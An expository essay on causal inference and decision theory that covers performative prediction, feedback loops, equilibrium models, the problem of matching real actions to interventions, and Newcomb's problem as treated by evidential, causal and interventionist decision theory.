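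As in the expected inflation example, the bank's model is missing an arrow, this time from the forecast to the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) is what a do-intervention on the deployed model would produce in the underlying causal graph. The rule that sets the default rate, "10 plus half the forecast", never changed. Retraining doesn't add the missing arrow. A bank that reaches a forecast of 20% by retraining knows that 20% of these borrowers default, but its model still doesn't show that a forecast of 0 would have lowered the rate to 10%.

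A predictive model can also affect the evidence it uses without affecting the outcome it predicts. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants learn how the bank's model scores them and alter details such as their number of open credit lines, which has no effect on whether they will repay. The model has therefore changed how many credit lines applicants have, so the old relationship between credit lines and repayment no longer holds.

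*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of related work, contrasts performative prediction with models that specify what people want and derive their responses from that, as Lucas did. Performative prediction assumes only that the response is smooth, so it can be used when nobody knows why people respond, but it helps less with a policy unlike any tried before.

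The 2020 framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This may not hold, because borrowers who have seen several bad forecasts might stop paying attention to them. Another survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so weaken later effects. It also covers generative models trained partly on their own output, where retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. The convergence results all require some limit on how strongly or abruptly the data respond to the model.

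### A thermostat that hides its own effect

Feedback can make a strong cause look like no cause at all. Suppose that a house follows

Indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + heating

with heating measured in the degrees it adds, and that a thermostat keeps the house at 20°C.

| Outdoor temperature | Heating | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

Someone with only these records might conclude that neither the heating nor the weather affects the indoor temperature. If they then switched the heating off to save money when it was 5°C outside, the house would cool to 5°C.

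The example is named after Milton Friedman, who in *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a fairly good one. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve has to adjust money growth to offset changes in output and in velocity, which is roughly how often each dollar changes hands. From 1988 to 1997 velocity rose, and the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, the Federal Reserve raised money growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low throughout. Friedman credited the steady prices to central banks that had at last begun to manage money properly, even though money growth and inflation appear unrelated in these figures.

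It was the economist Nick Rowe, not Friedman, who turned this into a warning about correlations, in a blog post that The American Prospect quotes. Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars, watching a driver keep a steady speed over hills. The pedal and the road both go up and down, while the speed hardly changes. In another passage, which Durusau quotes, Rowe argues that including the hills in the statistical analysis doesn't solve the problem, because any remaining variation in speed comes from the driver's mistakes. The table above has the same defect. It never contains two levels of heating at the same outdoor temperature, so it can't be used to separate the effect of heating from the effect of outdoor temperature.

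Feedback can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In one of Haavelmo's examples, a low interest rate leads firms to borrow more than households save, and the extra credit pushes prices up. Suppose the banks protect themselves for some years by raising the interest rate whenever lending exceeds saving. If each unit of excess lending raises prices by 2% a year and the interest rate by 1 point a year, then in the records prices will rise by 2% for every point the interest rate rises. A planner who concluded that higher rates cause higher prices would cut the rate to lower prices, and would raise them instead.

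None of this violates modularity. Disconnecting the thermostat and setting the heating by hand replaces one mechanism, and each degree of heating still raises the indoor temperature by one degree. The observer's graph was wrong because it lacked the arrow from heating to indoor temperature.

An agent that leaves the thermostat connected can make a different mistake. Suppose the house is at 20°C and the agent lights a fire that would add 3 degrees. The thermostat cuts the heating by 3 degrees, so the house stays at 20°C and the fire's total effect on its temperature is zero. A model from a house without a thermostat would predict 23°C because it omits the route from the fire through the thermostat to the heating.

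### A bathtub that settles

In the house, a device does the regulating. A bathtub with the tap running and the drain open regulates itself, because the water rises or falls until as much flows out as flows in. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, use this system, which Iwasaki and Simon had analysed in 1994, to show how a model of settled states can mislead. In simplified form it has three mechanisms:

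Rate at which the depth rises = inflow − outflow, up to a constant

Pressure = g × depth

Outflow = drain size × pressure

where g is the strength of gravity, set to 1 on Earth. Let the inflow be 10 litres a minute and the drain size 0.5. The tub settles when the outflow is 10 too. That takes a pressure of 20, which takes a depth of 20 cm.

This order of working things out gives a causal graph for the settled tub, by a method that Herbert Simon published in 1953. Inflow determines outflow, outflow and drain size determine pressure, and pressure and gravity determine depth:

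inflow → outflow → pressure → depth

While the tub is filling, the influence runs the other way, from depth to pressure to outflow. The settled graph still correctly predicts the effects of some actions. If somebody doubles the size of the drain, it predicts that the depth will fall to 10 cm and the outflow will stay at 10 litres a minute. Both predictions hold after a brief rush of water at 20 litres a minute.

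Suppose instead that somebody holds the water at a depth of 30 cm by adding more with a bucket. In the settled graph, depth is the last variable in the chain, so do(depth = 30) changes nothing else and the outflow stays at 10 litres a minute. In the real tub, deeper water presses harder and the outflow rises to 15 litres a minute, with the extra 5 coming from the bucket.

| Action | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
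|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Double the drain size | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Settled graph's prediction for do(depth = 30) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Hold the depth at 30 with a bucket | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Reduce gravity by a third | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The last row shows an action that does fit the settled graph's prediction. Blom and colleagues consider moving the tub to the moon, which changes the depth at which it settles and nothing else in the table. Reducing gravity by a third would give a depth of 30 cm. Weaker gravity produces that depth by changing the equation that links pressure to depth, which determines depth in the settled graph. The bucket produces it by overriding the equation that balances inflow and outflow, and leaves the link between pressure and depth unchanged.

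### Settling first or intervening first

The computer scientist Denver Dash described this difficulty in general terms in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003). He examined when the order of two operations on a model, letting the system settle and applying do, changes the result. The order matters for the tub. Letting it settle and then applying do(depth = 30) gives an outflow of 10, while applying do(depth = 30) and then letting it settle gives 15. The second order matches what the person with the bucket does. Dash argued in that paper and in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005) that causal reasoning from a settled model goes wrong when the order matters.

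The settled graph can also predict that a system will settle when it won't. Dash and Druzdzel (2001) proved that for a general class of settled models there are variables that nobody can manipulate without making the system unstable, so that it never settles again. Outflow is such a variable in the bathtub. If somebody fits a pump that removes exactly 8 litres a minute, whatever the pressure, the settled graph predicts that the water will drop to a steady 16 cm. But 10 litres a minute still come in, so the water rises until it overflows.

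More data on settled tubs would not reveal the mistake. Across many such tubs with different taps and drains, outflow doesn't vary with drain size, so a discovery algorithm would find no connection between the two. Yet if somebody holds the depth fixed and doubles the drain size, the outflow doubles, so drain size is a direct cause of outflow by Woodward's definition. Blom and colleagues find that the output of a standard discovery algorithm has no straightforward causal interpretation on data of this kind.

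One reply is to model the dynamics. An agent that keeps the three original mechanisms can replace the rule for depth with "depth = 30", let the rest of the system settle, and get 15. To model the pump, it replaces the rule for outflow and finds that the depth never stops rising. Each action replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, so modularity holds.

Modularity fails in the settled graph. Holding the depth with a bucket should replace only the rule for depth, but it also breaks the rule that outflow equals inflow. Adding an arrow from the bucket to outflow would fix the graph only for the bucket. The pump would need a different fix, and none could give the settled depth under the pump, because the depth never settles.

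An agent may not need the full dynamics if it keeps track of where each equation came from. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) sets every rate of change to zero but keeps each resulting equation attached to the variable whose rate it described. In the bathtub, the equation "inflow − outflow = 0" still belongs to depth, although depth doesn't appear in it. Replacing that equation with "depth = 30" gives an outflow of 15. For suitably stable systems, intervening on the dynamics and then letting the system settle can give the same result as intervening on the settled equations. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) extends this result to a class of random processes in discrete time. The bathtub is still awkward, because a rule for depth built from its equation may have to make depth a cause of itself. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) shows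 that ordinary causal models can fail to capture how some systems settle, and offers a more general kind of model that always captures it, provided that the system has a unique settled state under every intervention considered.

All these repairs need information about how the system changes over time, which measurements of its settled state don't contain. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives a precise sense in which a model of the settled state can still describe the system's causes correctly if the system settles much faster than its surroundings change. An agent that acts faster than the system settles can't rely on such a model. For example, someone who doubles the drain size and needs to know whether the pipe below will cope has to plan for 20 litres a minute.

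In *Intervening and Letting Go* (2021), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejects the demand that a causal model predict every intervention correctly. Weinberger argues that some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when somebody holds a certain variable fixed and one for when they let it vary, and that there is no basis for preferring either. On this view, the settled graph is a good model of a tub whose depth nobody is controlling. That seems right about the tub, but an agent with a bucket still has to know which model applies to its action, and the settled graph doesn't contain that information.

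## Which intervention does a real action carry out?

The bucket and the weaker gravity both gave the bathtub a depth of 30 cm, but the settled graph's prediction for do(depth = 30) was right only for the weaker gravity. Nothing in the graph shows which of the two do(depth = 30) refers to. A causal model doesn't list the physical actions that would carry out its interventions, so somebody has to match them, and a wrong match can ruin a plan even if the model fits every observation so far.

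### Two ways to raise cholesterol

The link is hardest to make for a variable that lumps several things together. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of low-density cholesterol (LDL) and high-density cholesterol (HDL). Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald give it some simplified numbers in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. With each quantity measured as a difference from its average,

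Heart disease score = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise

LDL and HDL vary independently and equally widely, so among people whose total is one unit above average, each is half a unit above average. Their score is higher by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model with the single arrow "total cholesterol → heart disease" and a slope of 0.5 fits the passive data perfectly.

| How the total rises by 1 | Change in heart disease score |
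|---|---|
| The model's prediction | +0.5 |
| LDL rises by 1 | +2 |
| HDL rises by 1 | −1 |
| Each rises by 0.5 | +0.5 |

If LDL rises by L and HDL by 1 − L, the score changes by 3L − 1, which can be any number because one kind of cholesterol can fall while the other rises.

Total cholesterol has no effect beyond the effects of its two parts, whereas the farmer's soil moisture had an effect of its own. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore has no single value, because it depends on how much each part changes. The forecast can be wrong even for a drug that changes nothing in the body except cholesterol.

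Body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) raises the same problem. A person can lower it by dieting, having gastric surgery or having a limb removed, and nobody would expect these to have the same effect on health. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) reports that many writers on the subject see no obvious standard action for controlling body mass index.

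Pearl answers that a model can't predict the effect of an action until someone specifies which variables the action affects, and how. Johnston and colleagues find this too strict. A person who changes diet also walks down different supermarket aisles, uses different pans and fills the kitchen with different smells. Nobody has to rule out each of these before concluding that an overweight person who loses weight on a high-protein diet will probably lower their risk of heart disease. Johnston and colleagues want a good model to cover the methods people actually use to control their weight, such as dieting and surgery, and don't mind if it fails for limb removal.

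Even the direction of a causal arrow can depend on the action. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show this with averages of variables that might stand for advertising and sales in two towns. In the first town, advertising determines sales. In the second, firms set their advertising budgets according to their sales. Raising advertising by 2 units in the first town raises both averages by 1, while raising sales there by other means raises only average sales. People who act only in the first town will therefore conclude that advertising drives sales, while people who act only in the second will conclude the opposite, and each group is right about its own actions.

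### Omar and Sofia

If a prediction fails, the model may be wrong, or the action may not have been the intervention the prediction was about. Jørgensen and colleagues use a dialogue between two characters, Omar and Sofia, to show how easily a person can exploit this ambiguity.

Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both follow bell curves centred on 0, with variances of 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. He knows that they have no confounder, but not which causes the other. The data fit both "B is A plus noise" and "A is half of B plus noise". Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to intervene with do(B = 5), and predicts that B will always be 5 while A varies as before.

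| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Passive data | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| Sofia's prediction for do(B = 5) | mean 0, variance 1 | always 5 |
| Omar's first attempt | mean 2, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 7 |
| Omar's second attempt | always 1 | always 5 |
| Omar's third attempt | mean 0, variance 1 | always 5 |

After Omar's first attempt, Sofia points out that B isn't 5. His second attempt sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. He asks whether this means that A doesn't cause B. Sofia tells him that he also intervened on A and must change only B. His third attempt gives the numbers she predicted.

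Sofia's prediction could mean that whenever somebody makes B equal to 5, A will vary as before. The second attempt refutes that, but Sofia doesn't accept the attempt as a test. She seems to mean that whenever somebody makes B equal to 5 without changing how A varies, A will vary as before. This is true whether A causes B or B causes A, so it can't be evidence for either.

A rival who thinks that B causes A could defend that view in the same way. On that graph, do(B = 5) should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. The rival could dismiss Omar's third attempt by saying that he must have disturbed A's mechanism, and tell him to keep trying until he got that mean and variance.

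### Four reasonable requirements

Sofia's excuse follows from the definition of an intervention, even though it looks like bad faith. Suppose we use that definition as a test, so that Omar's action counts as do(B = 5) only if it sets B to 5 and changes nothing else in the model. An action passes this test exactly when it produces the results that the model predicts for do(B = 5). Any model that fits the passive data then predicts every intervention correctly, because an action whose results contradict the prediction counts as some other intervention.

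The same defense is available for the cholesterol model. Raising LDL alone changes how heart disease relates to total cholesterol, so a defender can say that the drug intervened on both heart disease and cholesterol. Only a drug that raised both kinds of cholesterol equally would count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, and the forecast of 0.5 is correct for that drug.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. They use the word "interpretation" for a rule that determines which interventions, if any, each action counts as. They take for granted that an action counted as do(B = 5) must at least make B equal to 5, and they list four further requirements that a good interpretation might be expected to meet:

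- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** If an action creates a dependence between variables that the graph rules out, it doesn't count as any intervention.

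Their impossibility result is that any interpretation meeting all four must be the circular one, at least for actions that change the results. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d.

1. By D4, the results of the action fit the graph.
2. The model therefore has some intervention b that predicts exactly these results, even if b has to replace every mechanism at once.
3. Add b to the interventions under consideration. By D1, the action counts as b.
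4. By D3, it still counts as d.
5. By D2, d and b predict the same results, so the prediction for d was correct.

An action can therefore count as d only if the prediction for d comes true. Omar's second attempt counts as b, which here is do(A = 1, B = 5). So it can't also count as do(B = 5), because Sofia's model predicts something different for that intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that looking at how Omar did it, and perhaps finding that his hand touched A, doesn't settle the question. Describing what his hand did requires another, more detailed causal model, which needs its own interpretation, and so on. The regress can stop where nobody doubts what an intervention is. Their example is an artificial neural network, where the program itself is the causal model and a researcher can set the activation of one neuron directly. They think such cases are rare.

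The worry seems less serious for a barometer than for an economy. An experimenter who nails a barometer's dial in place has good reason, before seeing any results, to think that the nail doesn't affect the atmosphere. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that touching one part of a machine is clearly not an intervention on a distant part, but a variable like gross national product has no location. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that in established sciences, protocols, background knowledge and custom often settle which intervention an action carries out. They doubt that the same customs will be shared when a language model proposes the experiments, a human scientist carries them out, and the model judges the results.

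### What each way out costs

Experiments can count against a model only if we drop one of the four requirements. Dropping D3 works in principle, but the authors offer their example only to complete the argument and don't expect anyone to use it. Dropping D4 doesn't help enough, because a graph that joins every pair of variables rules out no dependence, so experiments still can't count against it. Sofia's graph of A and B is one such graph.

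Giving up D1 allows a stricter rule, under which an action counts only as a "perfect" intervention, one that cuts a variable off from its causes. Any other variable counts as untouched if it still depends on its own causes, or if it has none and varies as before. Under this rule, raising LDL by one unit counts as raising total cholesterol by one unit. The model predicts that the score will change by 0.5, but it changes by 2, so the model fails. This failure can be discovered without knowing that cholesterol comes in two kinds. The drawback is that a graph that describes the system well can also fail, if an available action fully replaces one mechanism and slightly alters another.

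Giving up D2 allows a rule that ignores whatever else an action did. Omar's second attempt then counts as do(A = 1), as do(B = 5) and as both together. Under Sofia's model, A should vary as before when do(B = 5) is carried out, so the attempt refutes the model, even though she is right in the story that A causes B. Any available action that changes two mechanisms can refute a correct model in this way. In one case constructed in the paper, every action changes two mechanisms in a coordinated way, and the graph with its arrow reversed passes every test while the original fails.

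Under this rule, neither causal direction works between total cholesterol and heart disease. If heart disease caused total cholesterol, the passive data would imply that raising the heart disease score by 1 raises total cholesterol by one sixth. But raising LDL by half a unit raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by a half. The authors conclude that there may be no valid causal model for these two variables with these actions.

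A less strict rule counts only the simplest action that would make the intended change. Suppose someone wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart, and researchers pay volunteers to try it. If the volunteers also start exercising hard to protect themselves, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. The rule excludes this combination because exercising isn't part of the simplest way to take up smoking. It allows smoking breaks and carrying a lighter, which anyone who smokes will need.

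This rule gives up both D1 and D2, and it needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the model. The choice matters a good deal. In another of the paper's examples, an agent stands between three squares on its left and three on its right. The two outer squares on the left give +1 and the middle one gives −1, and the signs are reversed on the right. In the passive data the agent picks a square at random.

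| Side | Average reward in the passive data | Reward at the nearest square |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +1/3 | −1 |
| Right | −1/3 | +1 |

The model "side → reward" is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick any left-hand square at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the middle squares are the nearest. An agent that trusted the model and disliked walking would go left and lose 1 every time, when going right would have gained it 1, even though all its measurements were correct.

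### When past data can justify treating an action as an intervention

Each of these rules assigns a meaning to the interventions in a given model. Johnston and colleagues instead start with a person's options and ask when the data would justify treating them as interventions. In their example, a novelist who wants to sell as many books as possible is choosing between romance and science fiction. She has a large set of sales records, from which a discovery algorithm has produced a graph where sales depend on the genre and on the author's average past sales. For authors with her average past sales, romances sell better.

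The variable "genre" records how the bookseller classifies the finished book, and a lot happens between the novelist's decision to write a romance and that classification. She may have written only science fiction and be bad at romance. Or she could write something that any reader would call science fiction, but design it so that the bookseller's algorithm files it under romance. In the model, writing a bad romance and writing the misclassified science fiction would both be do(genre = romance).

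Her problem would disappear if sales responded to genre and past sales by one unknown rule, the same for every book in the records and for her next book, whatever she did. Deciding to write a romance makes it more likely that the shop will call the book a romance, and it can't change her past sales, so she should write one. Johnston and colleagues call this assumption conditionally independent and identical responses. It may suit a light switch or a piece of computer code. They prove that it is equivalent to a symmetry in the data, and the symmetry shows how much it asks of a novelist. She would have to regard two sources of evidence as equally informative about her next book, given enough of each:

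- the sales of many books in both genres that she wrote herself
- the sales of as many books by other people

Few novelists would accept that before looking at the data, even if it later turned out to be true.

They prefer to assume precedent, which means that everything she might do has been done before, in every situation she might be in, and the results are somewhere in the records, though she doesn't have to know which ones. For instance, some science fiction writers with no experience of romance must have already tried it. This is much easier to believe than that all authors are alike.

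Precedent has to be combined with an observed independence and with a condition that the mechanisms are, roughly, not tuned to one another. Suppose, as an invented example, that the records also show how many romances each author had written before, and that this number doesn't help predict sales once one knows the genre and the author's average. Then either experience doesn't matter, or it does and something else cancels its effect exactly. Under the condition on mechanisms, exact cancellation has probability zero. If experience doesn't matter, the novelist's own lack of it is no reason to distrust the records. When all three assumptions hold, Johnston and colleagues prove that the response of one variable to another is the same in the records and under the decision maker's own actions, which is what treating an action as an intervention requires.

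The paper's defense of the condition on mechanisms still relies on assumptions about which of certain variables cause which. The novelist also can't easily check for precedent, because the records show genres and sales but not how each author went about writing the book. If nobody has disguised science fiction as romance, the records contain no evidence about what happens to someone who does. An agent could make it a policy to avoid unprecedented actions, but the theorem itself covers only actions that have a precedent.

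### Starting from the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia go further and make actions the basic notion. Someone first lists the "elementary" actions, and this list determines which variables cause which. By their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

They apply this to a person with a savings account and a current account, who can move money between them and pay money into or out of the current account. Invented balances show how it works.

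| Action | Savings | Current account | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | current = 500 − savings |
| Move 50 into savings | 350 | 150 | current = 500 − savings |
| Pay 100 into the current account | 300 | 300 | current = 600 − savings |

A transfer changes the savings balance but preserves the relation between the two balances, while a payment changes that relation and leaves savings alone. So the savings balance causes the current balance. If wages went into the savings account instead, the current balance would cause the savings balance. Whether a transfer counts as an intervention on savings therefore depends on what other actions are possible, although the transfer itself is the same in both cases.

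The results can also differ from the physical order of events. In a cigarette machine, putting in the money causes the packet to come out. But if the variables are the number of packets sold in a day and the money taken, then by the definition, packets sold cause money taken. This is because talking smokers out of buying reduces both, while a small price rise changes only the money.

This may look like a play on words, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that some of their examples are artificial. They argue in defence that the arrows fit together with ordinary causes outside the system. If interest rates affect how much a person transfers, the larger graph is "interest rate → savings → current account". This graph gives the correct pattern of dependence among all three variables, provided that separate, independent influences determine the payments.

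The approach conflicts with modularity, as they also acknowledge. For example, if money in a row of accounts can move only between neighbours and can enter or leave only at one end, moving that entry point to the other end reverses every arrow, including those between accounts that nobody has touched. If mechanisms were separate parts of the world, a change at the end of the row shouldn't affect the mechanisms elsewhere.

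Jørgensen and colleagues object to a different feature of the definition, its requirement that larger graphs have at least one elementary action on every variable. A doctor may be able to choose who receives a drug but not to change the patients' ages or how the drug works. Her graph is then invalid under the definition, even though she can rely on it because nothing she does alters those other mechanisms.

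A list of actions can also show which variables to use. If a model uses savings and the total balance instead of the two accounts, a transfer changes only savings and a payment changes only the total, so neither variable needs an arrow to the other. An agent with one drug for LDL and another for HDL should model the two kinds of cholesterol separately, because neither drug preserves the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease. An agent whose only drug raises both equally can keep total cholesterol as a single variable, and its forecast of 0.5 will be right.

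The theory can't determine what counts as elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave that question open. The answer can change over time. If a new drug that raised only HDL came onto the market, the second agent would need a new model before using it, even though cholesterol's effect on the heart had not changed.

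## Is an agent's own choice an intervention?

Suppose a drug raises only HDL, and most people who choose to take it also exercise. Their hearts will be healthier than average partly because of the exercise. Their choice fails Woodward's fourth condition, that an intervention be independent of the other causes of the outcome. A coin toss would meet this condition, but the choice of an agent that decides for reasons may not, because it has causes, some of which may also affect the outcome.

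In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher discussed, but did not endorse, the hypothesis that a gene causes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. There is good reason to think the hypothesis false, but philosophers still use it as a test case. If it were true, making a random group of people smoke would not raise their cancer rate. But when someone decides for herself to smoke, the gene may have contributed to her decision. She could treat the decision as the intervention do(smoke), which carries no information about her genes, or as one more observation of a smoker, which is evidence that she has the gene and a higher risk of cancer.

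### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1969. A player faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone.

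A natural graph for the problem has four arrows:

C → B, C → P, B → O, P → O

B is the player's choice, P is the prediction, and O is the money she gets. C is the disposition that leads to her choice, though some writers use her decision rule instead. Her choice can't affect the prediction because the predictor has already made it. The two are correlated because C is a common cause of both.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It gives each act x the value

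Value of x = sum over all states y of P(y | x) × V(x, y)

where V(x, y) is how much the agent values doing x in state y. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, the values are

One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000

Both boxes: 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000 = 51,000

Causal decision theory ignores any correlation between an act and things the act can't affect. Let p be the player's probability, before she chooses, that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Evidential theorists reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million, and causal theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality.

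### One formula for both sides

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of this debate is misplaced. In their view, both sides can use the evidential formula, and they differ only about whether x stands for the event of taking one box or for an action that brings that event about. Reuben Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes their summary that causal theorists think "an intervention occurs" when someone decides and evidential theorists think otherwise.

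We can see why this changes the answer by adding a variable I to the graph, with a single arrow I → B, to represent an intervention on the player's choice. Under the Causal Markov Condition, the standard assumption connecting graphs to probabilities, a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything it doesn't affect. Nothing in the graph causes I, and I affects neither C nor P, so I is independent of both. The probability of the million is therefore p whether the player intervenes to take one box or two. With these probabilities, the evidential formula recommends taking both.

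In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) returned to the proposal and extended it to "exotic" problems involving crystal balls and time travellers. Stern also credits him with the broader thesis that a causal model should make explicit both what someone assumes about a decision problem and which question they are asking. An argument about Newcomb's problem can then depend on whether a particular arrow belongs in the graph.

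Pearl holds that people should regard themselves as intervening in every genuine decision, and he puts P(y | do(x)) into the formula. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, warns that this notation is misleading because do(x) is not an event in the original model, so one cannot condition on it. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention can be a certain kind of conditional probability. Meek and Glymour's reconciliation needs something like Huber's view, since it gives both sides the same conditional formula. One way to meet this need is to treat I as an ordinary variable, with a probability for each of its values.

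Vassend also argues that causal decision theory does better in ordinary cases where nobody predicts anything. Suppose a computer works well most of the time, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. Leaving it alone won't change how well it works, and tinkering will probably make it worse. With some invented numbers, let it work with probability 0.9 if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she tinkers, and suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that she will tinker. Her overall probability that it will work is

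0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

Leaving the computer alone then raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, so doing nothing isn't neutral in evidential terms. The evidential formula still gives the right advice, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend thinks a decision theory should also capture the reasoning behind that advice, which is that doing nothing changes nothing. An agent reasons the same way when it uses passive data to forecast a system it doesn't touch.

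### Deciding without intervening

An intervention on the player's choice requires a cause of that choice that is independent of C. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that there may be no such cause. Suppose that C includes everything in the player's brain that bears on her choice, and that it determines what she does. Suppose also that the predictor makes mistakes only because it sees an imperfect sign of C. Then no event corresponds to do(one box), yet the player still has to make up her mind. A robot whose program determines its every move also has to decide, and Schwarz notes that many people study decision theory because they want to program artificial agents.

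Stern reaches a similar conclusion by asking why the predictor is sometimes wrong. The player can't tell whether she can intervene just from knowing that the predictor is right 95% of the time.

| Source of the predictor's errors | Can the player regard her choice as an intervention? |
|---|---|
| Changes in air pressure disrupt the predictor | No |
| Pure chance, with no further cause | No |
| Some players' choices have causes that the predictor can't track | Yes, if hers is one of them |
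| She doesn't know | She can't be sure |

Even if an independent cause exists, it may be useless to the agent. In another of Schwarz's examples, the player's disposition usually determines her choice, but random electromagnetic disturbances in her muscles occasionally make her take one box. The disturbances are independent of C, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. If she calculated the value of do(one box) from them, she would learn what to expect when a twitch makes her take one box. But she can't decide to twitch, and she needs to know what to expect if she takes one box on purpose.

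### A correlation that survives the intervention

Stern found that even when an agent's decision is an independent cause and fully under her control, conditioning on it can mislead her if she is unsure of the probabilities in her model.

Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, illustrates the difficulty with two weather forecasters. Someone is certain that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai have no causal connection of any kind. The first forecaster gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the second gives each a chance of 0.4. One of them is right, and at first they seem equally likely to be, so the probability of bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. When it rains in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as likely to be right as the second, and the probability of bad air in Shanghai rises to about 0.67. This reasoning is sound, even though each forecaster treats the two events as independent.

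The same thing can happen when the evidence is the agent's own decision. In an example from Schwarz, an agent considers two hypotheses about the chances equally likely. Let I = 1 be her decision to act and O an outcome that she wants but can't affect. Under H1, I = 1 and O each have a chance of 0.9, and under H2 each has a chance of 0.1. I and O are independent under both hypotheses.

Before she decides: P(O) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

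If she decides to act: P(H1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

So: P(O | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Deciding to act is evidence for H1, which makes O likely. The same working gives 0.18 if she decides not to act. Meek and Glymour's formula therefore gives her a strong reason to act, although she is certain that acting does nothing to bring O about. (Stern's own figures are milder, with a rise from 0.5 to 0.56.)

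The Causal Markov Condition holds within each hypothesis, but an average of two hypotheses may not satisfy it. So even if every choice were an intervention, an agent unsure of the chances could not use the evidential formula to get the causal theorists' answer.

### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Stern's repair is to evaluate each act separately under every hypothesis and then average the results, using the probabilities the agent had before deciding. In his "interventionist decision theory", a hypothesis K consists of a causal graph and a set of chances that fit it, and an act a has the value

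U(a) = sum over all K of P(K) × V(do(a), K)

The decision no longer changes the weights on the hypotheses, so the spurious correlation disappears.

| Method | Weight on H1 | Probability of O |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on deciding to act | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Condition on deciding not to act | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Stern's average, for either decision | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Schwarz accepts the averaging but argues that it makes interventions redundant. In Newcomb's problem, the player can consider two hypotheses with the same graph, one in which the predictor certainly predicted one box and one in which it certainly predicted two. Within either hypothesis, her choice can't be evidence about the prediction, because the prediction is already certain. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each hypothesis, so it is better on average, and she can work this out without the do-operator. It therefore doesn't matter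 whether a suitable intervention exists or whether she controls it. Schwarz notes that this is more or less the causal decision theory that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had proposed by the early 1980s, with causal models as the hypotheses.

Stern prefers to keep interventions. Lewis's hypotheses specify in full how everything the agent cares about depends on what she does, which is too much detail for any human to work with. A causal model can leave out most of the world, as long as it includes the common causes of the variables it contains.

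Schwarz's shortcut works only if each hypothesis settles everything the choice might be evidence about. Suppose a smoker's only hypothesis is Fisher's graph with population-wide frequencies. Conditioning on smoking within that hypothesis would raise her probability of having the gene. To get the causal theorists' answer, she would have to use the do-operator or split the hypothesis in two, one with the gene and one without. An agent can therefore dispense with interventions in principle, but only if it already knows which facts its choice can't affect and divides its hypotheses accordingly.

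The spurious correlation would also vanish if H1 and H2 gave the agent's decision the same chance, because the decision would then not be evidence for one over the other. Stern considers two ideas that would guarantee this. One is that an agent making a genuine choice is always certain how likely she is to choose each option. The other, which is stronger, is that a choice is genuine only if all the options are equally likely. If genuine choices are interventions, either idea would rescue Meek and Glymour's proposal in ordinary cases.

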